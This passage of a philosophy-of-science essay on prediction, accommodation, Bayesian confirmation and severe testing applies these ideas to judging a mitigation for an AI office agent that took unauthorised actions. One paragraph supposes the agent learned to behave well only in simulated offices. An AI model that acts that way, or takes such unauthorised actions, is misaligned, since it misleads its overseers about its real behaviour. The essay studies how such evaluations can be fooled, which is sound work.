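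In return, the detail makes the awkward evidence more probable. Wilcox (2023), in *Ad hocness, accommodation and consilience*, calls this exchange the likelihood-prior trade-off and works out when it pays. Suppose there are two competing ideas and someone rescues one of them by adding an extra assumption. The rescue succeeds if:

probability of evidence on the rival idea ≤ probability of evidence on the rescued idea with the assumption × probability of the assumption if the rescued idea is true

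Wilcox applies this to a modern creationist with a view like Gosse's, who thinks that the world is 12,000 years old and that God buried the dinosaur fossils to test people's faith. If God buried them, the fossils are certain to exist. But Wilcox puts the probability of the burial at only 0.01, even if the world is young, and the probability of such fossils in an old world at 0.5. Since 0.5 is far more than 1 × 0.01, the fossils still count heavily against a young world, and Wilcox calls the burial assumption ad hoc. By contrast, someone might feel ill after taking a medicine she believed to be safe, and then remember that her dinner contained something she is allergic to. She is also explaining away unwelcome evidence, but she already has good reason to accept the explanation, so her illness counts very little against her belief that the medicine is safe.

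This account needs no separate rule against ad hoc hypotheses, as Howson and Peter Urbach argued in *Scientific Reasoning*, their textbook of Bayesian philosophy of science. Following Hempel, they defined an ad hoc theory as one introduced only to save a hypothesis from adverse evidence, and they called the idea that such theories are inferior "badly flawed". Their counterexample was Neptune, which astronomers proposed purely to save Newtonian theory and then found. They thought philosophers had misread the examples that seemed to support the rule.

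In *Howson and Urbach vs Popper* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2018), Alan Forrester quotes the passage and objects that it misrepresents Popper. Popper accepted an auxiliary hypothesis if it made the whole system more testable, and positing a new planet does so because astronomers can look for it. The objection is fair, since Neptune is a counterexample to Hempel's wording but not to Popper's.

Bayesians can use the urn example against Popper's version. Suppose someone believes all the tickets are white, draws 1,000, gets 620 black ones, and concludes that about 62% are black. If the urn then burns, nobody can test her new hypothesis independently. Since she also introduced it to deal with a refutation, it meets Popper's definition of ad hoc, but the draws still support it very well. Making a hypothesis more testable also doesn't necessarily make it more credible. Velikovsky could have made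 his more testable, but no more credible, by adding that the ancient peoples' descendants would recover their lost memories next Tuesday.

Part of the disagreement is only about words. Howson and Urbach use "ad hoc" to describe why someone proposed a hypothesis, so by their definition the Neptune hypothesis was ad hoc, but this did not count against it. Wilcox reserves the term for failed attempts to rescue a theory, so by his definition the Neptune hypothesis was not ad hoc. All three agree that a bad rescue is bad because it is implausible.

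### What fitted data do for the general idea

Howson also derived how much support a fitted version gets. Let G be a general idea with one adjustable number, let E be evidence that fixes the number, and let F be the resulting fitted version, which implies E. Once E is known, G and F stand or fall together, because anyone who accepts G must now accept F. If E is also no more and no less probable on G than it is overall, then learning E leaves the probability of G unchanged. It follows that:

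probability of F after the evidence = probability of G before it

This is Worrall's result about sodium light, but Howson obtains it from the rules of probability alone.

Suppose G has a prior of 0.2 and E has a probability of 0.4. F, the fitted version, then starts at 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08, and rises to 0.2, a gain of 0.12. A rival theory that also has a prior of 0.2 but implies E with nothing to adjust rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5, a gain of 0.3. Howson regards the larger gain as a bonus for genuine prediction. But if the rival had started at 0.05, it would have risen only to 0.125, a gain of 0.075, which is smaller than F's gain of 0.12.

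Hudson complains that the bonus therefore comes from the priors and not from prediction, and that the method favours whatever people already believe. He is right about the bonus, which also depends on measuring support by subtracting the prior from the posterior. If we divide the posterior by the prior instead, E multiplies the probability of every theory that implies it by the same factor, here 2.5. The rival that started with the same probability as G ends up more probable than F because F's added detail gave it a lower prior. Dividing seems a better way to state the Bayesian position, since it gives prediction no more credit than fitting.

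Howson's result assumes that the fitted data are neutral about the general idea. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, show a case where this holds and explain why it often fails. They compare two general formulas for a quantity z, each with three adjustable numbers. One is z = ax + by + c, and the other is z = dx + ey² + f. Three measurements fix the numbers. When x and y are 1 and 2, z is 6; when they are 2 and 3, z is 8; and when they are 2 and 4, z is 12. The fitted versions are:

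z = −2x + 4y

z = −(6/7)x + (4/7)y² + 32/7

Both formulas fit the first three measurements perfectly. If each formula began with the same number of possible settings, all equally probable, those measurements don't change the odds between the formulas. A fourth measurement, at x = 3 and y = 4, gives 10. The formula with y² predicts 11 1/7 and the other predicts 10, so this measurement eliminates the formula with y². In this case, Bayes' rule gives the same result as the view that only fresh evidence can test a general idea.

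Steele and Werndl stress that this is a special case. If the measurements contain random error, no setting is completely ruled out, and the same data can both adjust the settings and change the odds between the formulas. The change in odds depends on how probable each formula made the data, averaged over its possible settings and weighted by their prior probabilities. A very flexible formula could have fitted many other results just as well, so it gave a low probability to the ones that occurred. Similarly, if one short rule about approval covers all 35 failures, the failures may favour the approach behind it, even though the developers read every one of them. They would not favour an approach that needed 20 exceptions to account for them.

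### The calculation for the office agent

Suppose for simplicity that the mitigation either removes the general cause of the unauthorised actions, so that the agent passes every case, or is a patch that fits the recorded cases. An informed colleague who has not seen the results gives the general fix a prior probability of 0.3 and the patch 0.7, so the prior odds of a general fix are 3 to 7.

The developers revised the mitigation until it passed all 35 tasks. This procedure would end in a perfect score whether the mitigation was a patch or a general fix, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of a general fix stays at 0.30.

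If the developers had instead written the mitigation once and run the 35 tasks once, it could have failed some of them. Suppose a patch written in one attempt would pass all 35 half the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 0.5, or 2, which raises the odds to 6 to 7 and the probability to 0.46.

The developers who kept revising their mitigation could now open the 5 unread failures. If a patch stops each one with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it stops all five with probability 0.5⁵, or 1/32. If the mitigation stops all five, the likelihood ratio is 32, the odds of a general fix become 96 to 7, and its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.93.

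The log shows the same 35 passes whether the developers made one attempt or fifty, but the passes are weaker evidence after fifty because some patch was then bound to produce them. Bayesians can therefore account for the design procedure through the likelihoods, as part of the background knowledge, without a special rule about used evidence. Maher also defends prediction on Bayesian grounds, but he goes further and asks what success reveals about the designer's method.

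This answers part of an objection from Deborah Mayo. In *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2020), she argues that a logic based only on data and hypotheses has trouble capturing what is wrong with ad hoc repairs, because that requires knowing how the hypothesis came about. Bayes' rule can account for that history, but only if the person using it includes it. Someone given the log but not told about the revisions might reasonably use a ratio of 2 and arrive at 0.46.

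The history also matters less when a reviewer can read the mitigation, as she can with the list or the approval rule, because the number of revisions then tells her little more. If the mitigation is further training, the procedure is one of the few clues she has. (All these probabilities belong to someone who does not yet know the results. As Mayo (2017), in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson*, points out, data that are known before anyone builds a hypothesis to fit them raise what philosophers call the problem of old evidence.)

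### Where the numbers come from

Nothing in Bayes' rule says that the prior should be 0.3. It could reasonably be much lower or higher, and the results change with it:

| Prior probability of a general fix | Revised until all 35 pass | Single attempt, all 35 pass | Revised, then all 5 unread cases pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
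| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

The people who designed the mitigation are likely to choose a row near the bottom. A team that started at 0.60 and revised the mitigation until everything passed is still at 0.60, and the 35 passes could not have corrected that number.

Textbook problems supply the prior. Henry Kyburg's *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning* uses an example with two urns, and the classical form of Bayes' theorem it presents begins with a probability distribution over the hypotheses. If a coin toss decides between the urns, each has an undisputed prior of one half. Few mitigations come with such a distribution. John Norton argues in *Material Induction* (2021) that probabilistic methods work very well where the facts of a domain warrant them, but that their users must show in each case that the facts do warrant them.

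A company could meet Norton's demand in part by keeping records. If 6 of its last 20 mitigations had held up on new cases, 0.3 would be a defensible prior for a mitigation of the same general type. More fresh evidence also reduces the influence of the prior. After 20 unread cases instead of 5, the likelihood ratio would be about a million, and even a sceptic who began at 0.01 would end above 0.99.

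That figure depends on the guess that a patch stops half of the unread cases. The 5 unread failures came from the same run as the 35 and may resemble them closely, so a patch might stop each one 80% of the time. The probability of a general fix would then rise only to 0.57, not 0.93. If the 5 cases were so alike that a patch would stop all or none of them with equal probability, they would count as a single case and the probability of a general fix would be 0.46.

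Mistakes in the list of alternatives are harder to correct. Suppose that the further training taught the agent to recognise simulated offices and to behave well in them. The agent would then pass the 35 tasks, the 5 unread ones, and any others that the simulator produced. If the priors are 0.2 for a general fix, 0.1 for good behaviour only in simulations and 0.7 for a patch, the 5 passes bring them to about 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07. The probability of the new-tests claim is again 0.93, because a patch is now improbable. But a general fix is still twice as probable as good behaviour only in simulations, and passing more simulated tasks would not change that ratio. A team that never thought of this alternative would read the 0.93 as the probability that the mitigation works in real offices.

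## The view that a test counts only if it would have exposed a failure

A silent smoke alarm is reassuring only if it would have sounded in a fire. Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on this idea. She leaves out prior probabilities and asks how good a test was at catching the relevant mistake.

Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, states the requirement in two parts. A claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim, and if the test would very probably have given a worse fit had the claim been false. As a number:

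severity = 1 − probability of a result at least this good if the claim is false

In the earlier example, a useless filter would pass the test 30% of the time. If a filter passes, the claim that it works has passed with severity 0.7, whatever the developer thought of the filter beforehand. The 0.7 is the probability that the test would catch a useless filter, not the probability that the filter works, which Bayes' rule put at 25%. Statisticians usually want a severity of at least 0.95.

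Mayo once thought that testers should fix their hypotheses before seeing the data. In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (2014), she recalls that a dent in her 1976 Camaro helped change her mind. She looked for a car whose tail fin matched the dent, and the police had its driver back it into hers. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. She had used the dent to find the culprit, but it was still excellent evidence against him because hardly any other car would have fitted.

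### Two meanings of "no matter what"

Giere had argued that facts used to build a hypothesis cannot test it, because the hypothesis is certain to fit them no matter what. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, replies that "no matter what" has two meanings. It can mean that some hypothesis will fit whatever the data are, or that the hypothesis will fit whether or not it is true. Only the second kind of guarantee prevents the facts from testing the hypothesis.

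Her simplest example is the average score of the students in her logic class on the SAT, an American college admission test. She adds up the scores, divides by the number of students and gets 1121. This method would have given her a figure that fitted the scores whatever they were, but it could not have given her 1121 if the average were something else. The claim that the average is 1121 therefore passes with the highest possible severity, and more testing would add nothing.

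Opinion polls are a less extreme case. If 45% of a random sample approve of the president and the margin of error is 3 points, the pollster concludes that between 42% and 48% of the population approve. Her result was bound to fall inside this range because she built the range around it. Yet such ranges miss the true figure in only about 5% of polls, whatever that figure is, so the severity is 0.95. Mayo contrasts this with a wishful pollster who concludes from every poll that at least half the population approve, and who would do so even if it were false.

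Iseda points out in *Use-Novelty, Severity and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives* that Giere once wrote that such a test passes the hypothesis whether it is true or false. If Giere meant this, he was asserting the stronger of the two meanings, not confusing them, and the class average example shows that the stronger claim does not hold in general.

On this view, the value of the office agent's score of 35 out of 35 depends on how easily a bad mitigation would have reached it too, so the developers' determination to get that score does not by itself make it worthless.

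### Searching until something turns up

*Hunting and Snooping* (Mayo 1996) gives an example, taken from the statistician Leslie Kish, in which reusing evidence misleads. In the late 1940s, researchers looked for links between how parents had weaned and toilet-trained their children and the children's later personalities. They ran 460 tests, each with a 5% chance of finding a "significant" link by luck alone. Eighteen links came out significant, and 11 of these went in the direction that Freudian theory predicted, such as a link between late bladder training and little nail-biting. Luck alone would be expected to produce 23 significant links (5% of 460), more than the researchers found, even though each link looks credible on its own.

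Someone who reports the 11 links as if nobody had run the other tests understates the risk of error. The sociologist Hanan Selvin calculated the true risk for a smaller search. If a researcher makes 20 independent comparisons and there is no real difference anywhere, the probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. The link she announces has therefore passed with severity 0.36, not 0.95. (Comparisons made on the same children are not independent, and Selvin warned that this makes the exact figure very hard to work out.)

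Clark Glymour and three colleagues, who had written a program that searches data for causal models, objected that this means judging a search by the worst case, in which nothing is connected. Researchers, they argued, usually have good reason to think that some connections are real. Mayo can grant this and reply that a search that would probably have found a link even if none existed adds little to those reasons.

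### Rerunning the 35 tasks

The developers of the office agent face a similar worst case. Suppose that all tasks are equally hard and that the agent fails by chance in 4% of runs. It would then fail at about 40 tasks in 1,000, as it did, and would pass nearly all of the 35 tasks that the developers studied if it tried them again. With a mitigation that did nothing, the agent would pass all 35 with probability 0.96³⁵, or about 0.24. When it didn't, it would typically fail only one or two, and each further revision would give it another chance at a perfect score.

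Cases chosen for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when measured again, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. For example, people who see a doctor when they feel worst often improve whatever the doctor does.

Leaving failures unread doesn't protect against this. The agent had also failed the 5 unread tasks, and if failures are pure chance, it would pass each one on a rerun with probability 0.96, even with a useless mitigation. It would pass all five with probability 0.96⁵, or 0.82. The Bayesian calculation that raised the probability of a general fix from 0.30 to 0.93 used a probability of 0.5 that a patch would stop each unread failure. With 0.96 instead, the probability of a general fix rises only to 0.34.

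Pure chance is an extreme assumption, though. If the agent fails each recorded task in 10% of runs, a useless mitigation passes all 35 tasks with probability 0.025. At a 20% failure rate, the probability is 0.0004. The developers can measure how often the failures recur by rerunning the tasks without the mitigation.

Suppose the developers take the task in which the agent emailed a draft contract to a client, and run it 20 times without the mitigation and 20 times with it. The agent fails every run without the mitigation and none with it. If the mitigation made no difference, the 20 failures would be equally likely to fall anywhere among the 40 runs. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 runs from 40, and only one puts every failure among the runs without the mitigation. The claim that the mitigation reduces failures on this task has therefore passed an extremely severe test, even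 though the developers used the task to design the mitigation and kept revising it until the agent passed. The two sets of runs must differ only in the mitigation, so the developers should use the same version of the model for both and mix the order of the runs.

The result is weaker evidence that the failure *never* happens. An agent that still failed in 14% of runs would have failed at least once in 20 with probability 0.95, but for one that failed in 1% of runs, the probability is only 0.18. Running all 35 tasks 20 times each would be more informative, because an average failure rate of 0.5% would produce at least one failure in the 700 runs with probability 0.97.

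All these runs test the recorded-failures claim but hardly test the new-tests claim, since the list could pass them just as well as the approval rule could. Mayo makes a similar point about the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight. The predicted deflection was 0.87 arcseconds under Newton's theory, if gravity acts on light, and 1.75 under Einstein's. Photographs from Sobral in Brazil gave a measurement of 1.98, with a standard error of 0.18. Because this was more than six standard errors above Newton's figure, it was a severe test of the claim that light bends more than Newton's theory allows. But it tested only that part of Einstein's theory, and the rest could still have been wrong.

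### Three hundred fresh tasks

A severe test of the new-tests claim needs tasks on which a narrow mitigation would probably fail. Suppose the developers finish the mitigation, then draw 300 new tasks from the same simulator and see no unauthorised action. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.95. The claim that the rate is below 1% has therefore passed with severity of about 0.95.

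The same result is a less severe test of a stronger claim. The table gives the severity for several claims and sample sizes when no task fails. Each figure assumes that the true failure rate is exactly at the claimed limit, since a higher rate would be easier to detect.

| Claim about the failure rate on new tasks | No failure in 60 tasks | No failure in 300 tasks | No failure in 3,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
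| Below 4% | 0.91 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Below 1% | 0.45 | 0.95 | above 0.999 |
| Below 0.5% | 0.26 | 0.78 | above 0.999 |
| Below 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

The agent's original failure rate was about 4%, so 300 tasks without a failure leave little doubt that the mitigated agent does better on tasks of this kind. Whether it does well enough depends on how it is used. An agent that fails on 0.5% of tasks would still complete a 300-task test without failing about one time in five, and if it handled 10,000 tasks a day, it would take 50 unauthorised actions daily.

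If one of the 300 tasks fails, the severity of the claim that the rate is below 1% drops to 0.80. The developers might then want to blame the simulator and discard that run. Mayo does not forbid such explanations, even when the only evidence for them is the awkward result itself. At Sobral, a second set of photographs seemed to contradict Einstein, and the astronomers set it aside because their analysis of those same photographs indicated that the sun's heat had distorted the telescope's mirror. Mayo considers this legitimate because sound photographs would have been very unlikely to show such a distortion. Velikovsky's diagnoses of amnesia fail this standard because he would have made them whether or not anyone had forgotten anything. A developer who finds a crash in the simulator's log can discard the run on the same grounds as the astronomers, provided that he would also have discarded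 a successful run with the same crash.

### Neglected alternatives

Iseda accepts the class average as a case of harmless reuse but thinks it too unusual to settle much. In more ordinary cases, he argues, severity cannot separate good fitted claims from bad ones. Suppose someone tosses a coin four times, gets heads, tails, tails, heads, and then proposes that each toss was *certain* to land as it did. Mayo calls this kind of trick gellerization and assigns it a severity of zero, because some hypothesis of this form will fit any sequence.

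Iseda replies that if the coin is fair, that sequence had a probability of only 1/16. This particular hypothesis would therefore probably have failed, so its severity is about 0.94, nearly the same as the pollster's. Mayo can reduce the severity to zero by considering whichever hypothesis the tosser would have proposed. But then the pollster's severity is also zero, because she too always proposes a hypothesis that fits.

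Iseda's own explanation is that the pollster's possible ranges together cover every level of approval, so at least one of them must be true. But the coin tosser's possible hypotheses leave out the fair coin, which she would reject however the coin landed. Iseda calls this omission a systematic neglect of relevant alternatives.

Mayo's later work suggests counting how often each procedure leads to a false conclusion. If the coin is fair, the tosser's conclusion is false every time, while the pollster's is false in about 5% of polls. This separates the two procedures, but only once someone has considered that the coin might be fair. Mayo told Iseda that severity needs to be high only against the relevant alternatives that the research design specifies, which brings her view close to his. This restriction also gives severity the same weakness as the Bayesian calculation, since neither will reveal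 an alternative that nobody considered. A team that responds to every failure by blocking another action is a little like the coin tosser, because it never considers that the failures may have a general cause.

### Rigid and non-rigid severity

In 2004, the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober turned a related ambiguity into a dilemma. In their example, Marsha measures her desk with a tape measure, reads 150 centimetres and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres long. Under what they call the rigid version of severity, her claim passes because her procedure would not have fitted that particular claim so well if it were false. But a link found by searching through 20 factors also passes, because any one link, considered alone, had only a 5% chance of looking significant by luck.

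On the non-rigid version, we ask whether the procedure would have produced a fit no matter which claim it led to. The search now fails, as it should. But Marsha, who should pass, also fails because she always reports a length that matches her reading.

Mayo answers that she holds neither version. If the desk had been 200 centimetres long, Marsha would have reported about 200, but a tape measure is supposed to work that way, so this is no objection to her report. Mayo asks instead how often the whole procedure, including the way it selects claims, leads to a false claim. Measuring with a tape rarely does, while searching through 20 unconnected factors does so 64% of the time.

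The reply seems right, but it makes severity depend on what the tester would have done with other results. To work out the severity, a reviewer needs to know not only about the 35 passes but also how many revisions the developers made, how often they ran each task, and whether they would have announced a worse score. Even then, there may be no formula to apply. Mayo admits that she once expected statistics to supply general methods for calculating the effect of reuse, but found that in many cases it does not.

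### Worrall's complaint

Worrall has complained that Mayo's account restates his own. Both start from Popper's demand for severe tests, and both condemn Velikovsky. Worrall's conditional confirmation can also accommodate the class average, since anyone who accepts that the class has an average can deduce it from the scores. Mayo allowed in 1996 that there might be no disagreement if defenders of use-novelty object only to unreliable ways of fitting a hypothesis to data. In 2014 she still saw a difference, because defenders of use-novelty think that using data in design prevents a severe test, whereas she thinks it is one possible cause of a weak test.

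Mayo and Worrall now largely agree about evidence that was used to design the mitigation. They differ more about fresh evidence, because Mayo denies that novelty is enough to make a test good. The 5 unread failures are use-novel, meaning they played no part in the design, yet a useless mitigation would pass them 82% of the time if failures were pure chance. Worrall's distinction classifies such evidence but doesn't measure how weak it is.

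Judging evidence by severity can also make some disputes about history unnecessary. Giere and Worrall disagreed about whether Augustin Fresnel had used the known pattern of light at a straight edge to build his wave theory, and therefore whether the pattern was use-novel. Mayo thinks the committee that awarded Fresnel a prize had a better reason to be impressed, which was that his theory was off by more than a hundredth of a millimetre in only ten of 125 measurements. A theory that was badly wrong about diffraction would be unlikely to do so well.

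## The view that successful prediction shows the designer's method to be reliable

Outsiders rarely know enough about the developers' work to judge how severe a test was. Someone assessing a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) may learn only that the mitigation is further training and that it stopped the 5 failures nobody had read. Patrick Maher and several later philosophers think this success should impress her more than the 35 passes do, because it is evidence about the people who made the mitigation.

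*Predictivism* is the view that evidence supports a claim more strongly if the claim predicted it than if someone built the claim to fit it. Strong predictivists think that prediction is better in itself. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, objects that no current theory of justification explains why the origin of a hypothesis should matter in this way. Weak predictivists, who are more numerous, think that prediction matters only as a sign of something else that has merit. Prediction then adds little once that other thing has been confirmed directly, just as taking a feverish patient's temperature again adds little once a blood test has confirmed an infection.

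### Calling a coin

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, imagines a woman who watches 99 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin, with heads and tails in no apparent order. When asked for the results of the first 100 tosses, she lists the 99 she has seen and predicts heads for the 100th. In a second case, a man predicts all 100 results before the first toss. The first 99 tosses match his predictions, and he too has predicted heads for the 100th.

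Both people have asserted the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. But the people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the 100th toss at about one half in the woman's case and close to 1 in the man's. They thought the woman was probably guessing about the last toss, whereas the man must have a reliable way of predicting tosses.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Maher assumes for simplicity that a method is either completely reliable or no better than chance. If one method in a million is reliable, the odds that the man's method is reliable start at 1 to 999,999. A reliable method always predicts a toss correctly and guessing succeeds half the time, so each correct prediction doubles the odds.

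| Correct calls made in advance | Probability that the method is reliable | Probability that the next call is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| 20 | 51% | 76% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

After 10 correct calls, the man is still almost certainly a guesser. After 20, the chances are about even, because among a million callers there would be roughly one with a reliable method and one guesser who had been lucky 20 times. After 99, the odds in favour of a reliable method are more than 10²³ to 1. The woman's 99 correct answers don't change the odds that she has a reliable method, because anyone can read back known results whether or not they have one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the last toss remains an even bet.

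The assumption that methods are either perfect or useless is crude, because it implausibly implies that a man who called 98 coin tosses correctly and one wrongly must have been guessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Maher later allowed for every degree of reliability and still found an advantage for prediction.

Some philosophers had thought a Bayesian could not accept this, since the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence depends only on the hypothesis and the evidence. Maher replies that the total evidence can include the fact that someone predicted the tosses. If he is right, how someone arrived at a hypothesis can affect how well the evidence supports it, which philosophers of science had widely denied.

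Maher also shows when the advantage disappears. If we already know that the man's method is perfect, or that he is guessing, we learn nothing new about it from his 99 successes. The advantage can even reverse. Suppose an experimenter tosses the coin 100 times in secret. She shows a subject the first 99 results only if the 100th was heads, and otherwise asks for a prediction of the whole sequence. Anyone who knows this and learns that the subject saw the results can infer that the last toss was heads. Something similar could happen with mitigations if a company reported results on unread cases only when they were good. The reviewer would then have to consider how many disappointing results the company might have withheld.

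### The team's next mitigation

In the office example, the method is the developers' way of building mitigations. Suppose that a third of development teams are good at this and that 70% of their mitigations are general fixes, compared with 10% for the other teams. A mitigation from an unknown team then has a 0.30 probability of being a general fix, which is the prior in the earlier Bayesian calculation. If it stops all 5 unread failures, that probability rises to 0.93, as before.

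The reviewer's probability that the team is good also rises, from 0.33 to 0.73, and the probability that its next mitigation will be a general fix rises from 0.30 to 0.54. The 35 passes don't change either probability, because a poor team that keeps revising will get them too.

These gains depend on the test being hard to pass by luck. If the recorded failures were pure chance, even a useless mitigation would probably pass the unread tasks, and the probability that the team is good would rise only to 0.36. By comparison, a guesser has only one chance in 2⁹⁹ of passing Maher's coin test.

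### What a success might be a sign of

Other weak predictivists agree with Maher that successful prediction is a sign of something, but disagree about what. Peter Lipton thinks it is a sign that nobody has fudged the theory. Scientists who know of an awkward result may fudge a theory to fit it in ways that don't suit the rest of the theory, as defenders of phlogiston did when they gave phlogiston negative weight. They can't do this if they don't yet know the result.

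According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lipton argues that scientists who examine a finished theory are imperfect judges of whether its author has bent it. An author may find a repair natural when colleagues can see that it isn't, so it is useful to know that the author was under pressure to fit the result. Suppose the agent still overwrites a colleague's spreadsheet, one of the 35 office failures. The approval rule covers sending and deleting, so the developer adds that changing a spreadsheet counts as deleting it. After a week on the problem, he may think this is a sensible clarification, but a colleague would ask why it applies only to spreadsheets.

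Marc Lange questions whether Maher's example is really about prediction. He changes it so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. One person predicts them, another sees them before making any forecast, and both say that the 100th toss will continue the pattern. We now trust the two almost equally, although only one of them predicted the first 99 tosses.

Lange explains the difference using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's idea of an *arbitrary conjunction*, a set of claims in which support for one gives no support to the others, such as "the sun contains helium and 17 is a prime number". An irregular series of tosses looks like such a set, so the first 99 results give no reason to expect heads on the 100th. If someone predicts the series correctly, we start to suspect that something we haven't noticed connects the tosses. When the tosses alternate, we can already see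 the connection, so a successful prediction adds little.

The list of 35 blocked actions is an arbitrary conjunction, so if one entry stops an email to a client, that gives no reason to think that anything will stop the deletion of a folder. The approval rule is different, because if asking first prevents one kind of unauthorised action, it may well prevent others. On Lange's view, fitting a mitigation to known failures is risky because it tends to produce lists. If the result is clearly not a list, it matters much less that the developers read the failures before designing it.

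In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall rejects both readings of the coin examples and argues that his own account handles them better. His account could work for the woman, who sees the tosses first. If she proposes that the coin alternates, she needs only the first toss to work out the full sequence, so the other 98 results can support her idea. If the series is irregular, she needs all 99 results to construct the sequence, so none are left to support it. But the account explains her lack of support more readily than it explains why the man's successful predictions support his sequence so strongly. Maher's appeal to a hidden method still seems a natural explanation of the man's case.

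Roger White asks why a theorist *chose* a theory that fits the data. She may have designed it to fit, or her way of choosing theories may be reliably aimed at the truth. White asks about the choice because whether a theory implies certain data is a matter of logic, and logical facts have no causes. He thinks a popular argument for predictivism overlooks this when it claims that only a theory's truth can explain why it fits data nobody designed it to fit. He compares the theorist to an archer, whose arrow in the bull's-eye is evidence of good aim unless she put it there by hand.

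This is close to Maher's view, but White considers his own a form of strong predictivism. He thinks that prediction would keep some of its advantage even for someone who had all the evidence and background knowledge that scientists had at the time. The reliability of their reasoning depends on conditions that nobody can fully check, such as whether their instruments are accurate and their standards of evidence are sound. Successful predictions are evidence that these conditions hold.

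Eric Barnes, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on the subject, argues that whether a claim predicted a result depends on how the claim was endorsed, not on how anyone came up with it. The result counts as predicted if a credible person publicly gave the claim a high probability on grounds that did not include observing the result. Prediction is then a matter of degree, since someone can endorse a claim more or less firmly.

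Suppose a safety engineer writes, before anyone opens the five unread failures, that she is 90% sure the mitigation will stop them. On Barnes's account, her statement suggests to a reviewer that she has reasons for her confidence, perhaps from years of work on similar agents. If the mitigation then stops all five, this supports those reasons too, and through them the claim that the mitigation works. A colleague who becomes 90% sure only after seeing the five results reveals less about his other reasons, because his confidence may come mostly from the results.

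Barnes gives two versions of this comparison, each with an evaluator called Eva, a predictor called Peter and an accommodator called Alex. In one, Peter and Alex give the evidence the same likelihood ratio but end with different probabilities for the theory. In the other, they reach the same probability with different ratios. In both, Eva ends up more confident in the theory when Peter endorses it than when Alex does.

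This works only if the endorser's probability fits her evidence and background beliefs. Barnes calls such endorsers virtuous. If an engineer writes "90%" under every mitigation because her manager expects it, she is not virtuous, and her statement should not change the reviewer's confidence. Barnes thinks people are often suspicious of accommodation because someone who has already seen the results may be under social pressure to endorse a theory whatever its merits.

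Keynes had already attributed the apparent value of prediction to the prior grounds that a predictor usually has, but Barnes adds that a success can confirm those grounds. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober suggest that successful prediction may also indicate that the designer has not overfitted the data. Douglas and Magnus think that prediction gives different kinds of assurance in different situations, a view they call *pluralist instrumental predictivism*. This seems right for mitigations. Success on the unread failures is some evidence against fudging and some evidence of sound judgement, and a reviewer who cannot see how the developers worked has reason to worry about both.

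### A reviewer who can look inside

A reviewer who can read the mitigation has less need of successful prediction as a sign that the method is reliable. If the mitigation is the list, she can see that it will miss the next contract. If the developers reported that the list also stopped the 5 unread failures, she would suspect that someone had read them after all, or that those failures seldom recur, rather than conclude that the developers have a good method.

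With the approval rule, she can see for herself what connects the cases, so learning that the developers did not read the last 5 should change her opinion of the rule less. The philosopher David Harker makes this point more generally. He treats prediction as a fallible sign of explanatory power and, as Douglas and Magnus report, thinks the sign is unnecessary wherever one can judge explanatory power directly. He also worries that even weak predictivism may lead people to rate predictive success above other signs of a good theory, such as endorsement by reliable scientists.

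But reading a rule does not show how the agent will behave under it. The agent might send a document without recognising that the recipient is outside the company, or might ask for approval in words that mislead the user. A run on the unread tasks could reveal such failures even if the reviewer understands the rule well. Douglas and Magnus similarly observe that, in science, making and testing a prediction at least produces additional evidence.

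They also doubt that the fully informed evaluator is a useful standard, because no scientist has ever been fully informed. When a mitigation consists of further training, even the developers cannot tell from the weights what the agent has learned. White's argument is somewhat persuasive here, because a reviewer who has read every document may find the training method convincing but be wrong about what makes such methods convincing, and success on unread cases is evidence that she is not wrong.

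### What persuaded the chemists

Maher supports his view with the reception of Mendeleev's periodic table. In 1871 the table covered 62 known elements and left gaps, and Mendeleev described in detail three undiscovered elements that he thought would fill them. Chemists were sceptical. Others had looked for patterns among the elements without much success, and John Newlands had been mocked for his "law of octaves" in 1866. Then chemists discovered gallium and, four years later, scandium, both of which matched Mendeleev's descriptions. Confidence in his third prediction then rose sharply. The Royal Society gave him its Davy Medal in 1882, four years before Clemens Winkler discovered the third element, germanium.

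Maher argues that the amount of evidence cannot explain this change. If chemists had known gallium and scandium from the start, the table would have rested on 64 elements instead of 62, which is hardly a stronger basis for believing in a further one. He concludes that chemists were impressed because Mendeleev had *predicted* the two elements, which showed that looking for patterns was a reliable method.

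The historian Stephen Brush reached a similar conclusion about the periodic table, though he usually found the opposite. His studies of the bending of starlight, Hannes Alfvén's theories of electrically charged gas in space, and the revival of the big bang theory suggested that scientists gave no special weight to facts discovered after the theory. Eric Scerri and Worrall examined the reception of the periodic table in detail and disputed Brush's account. They argued that the timing of discoveries did not play an important part and that the episode supports Worrall's view that evidence counts fully if scientists did not need it to build the theory.

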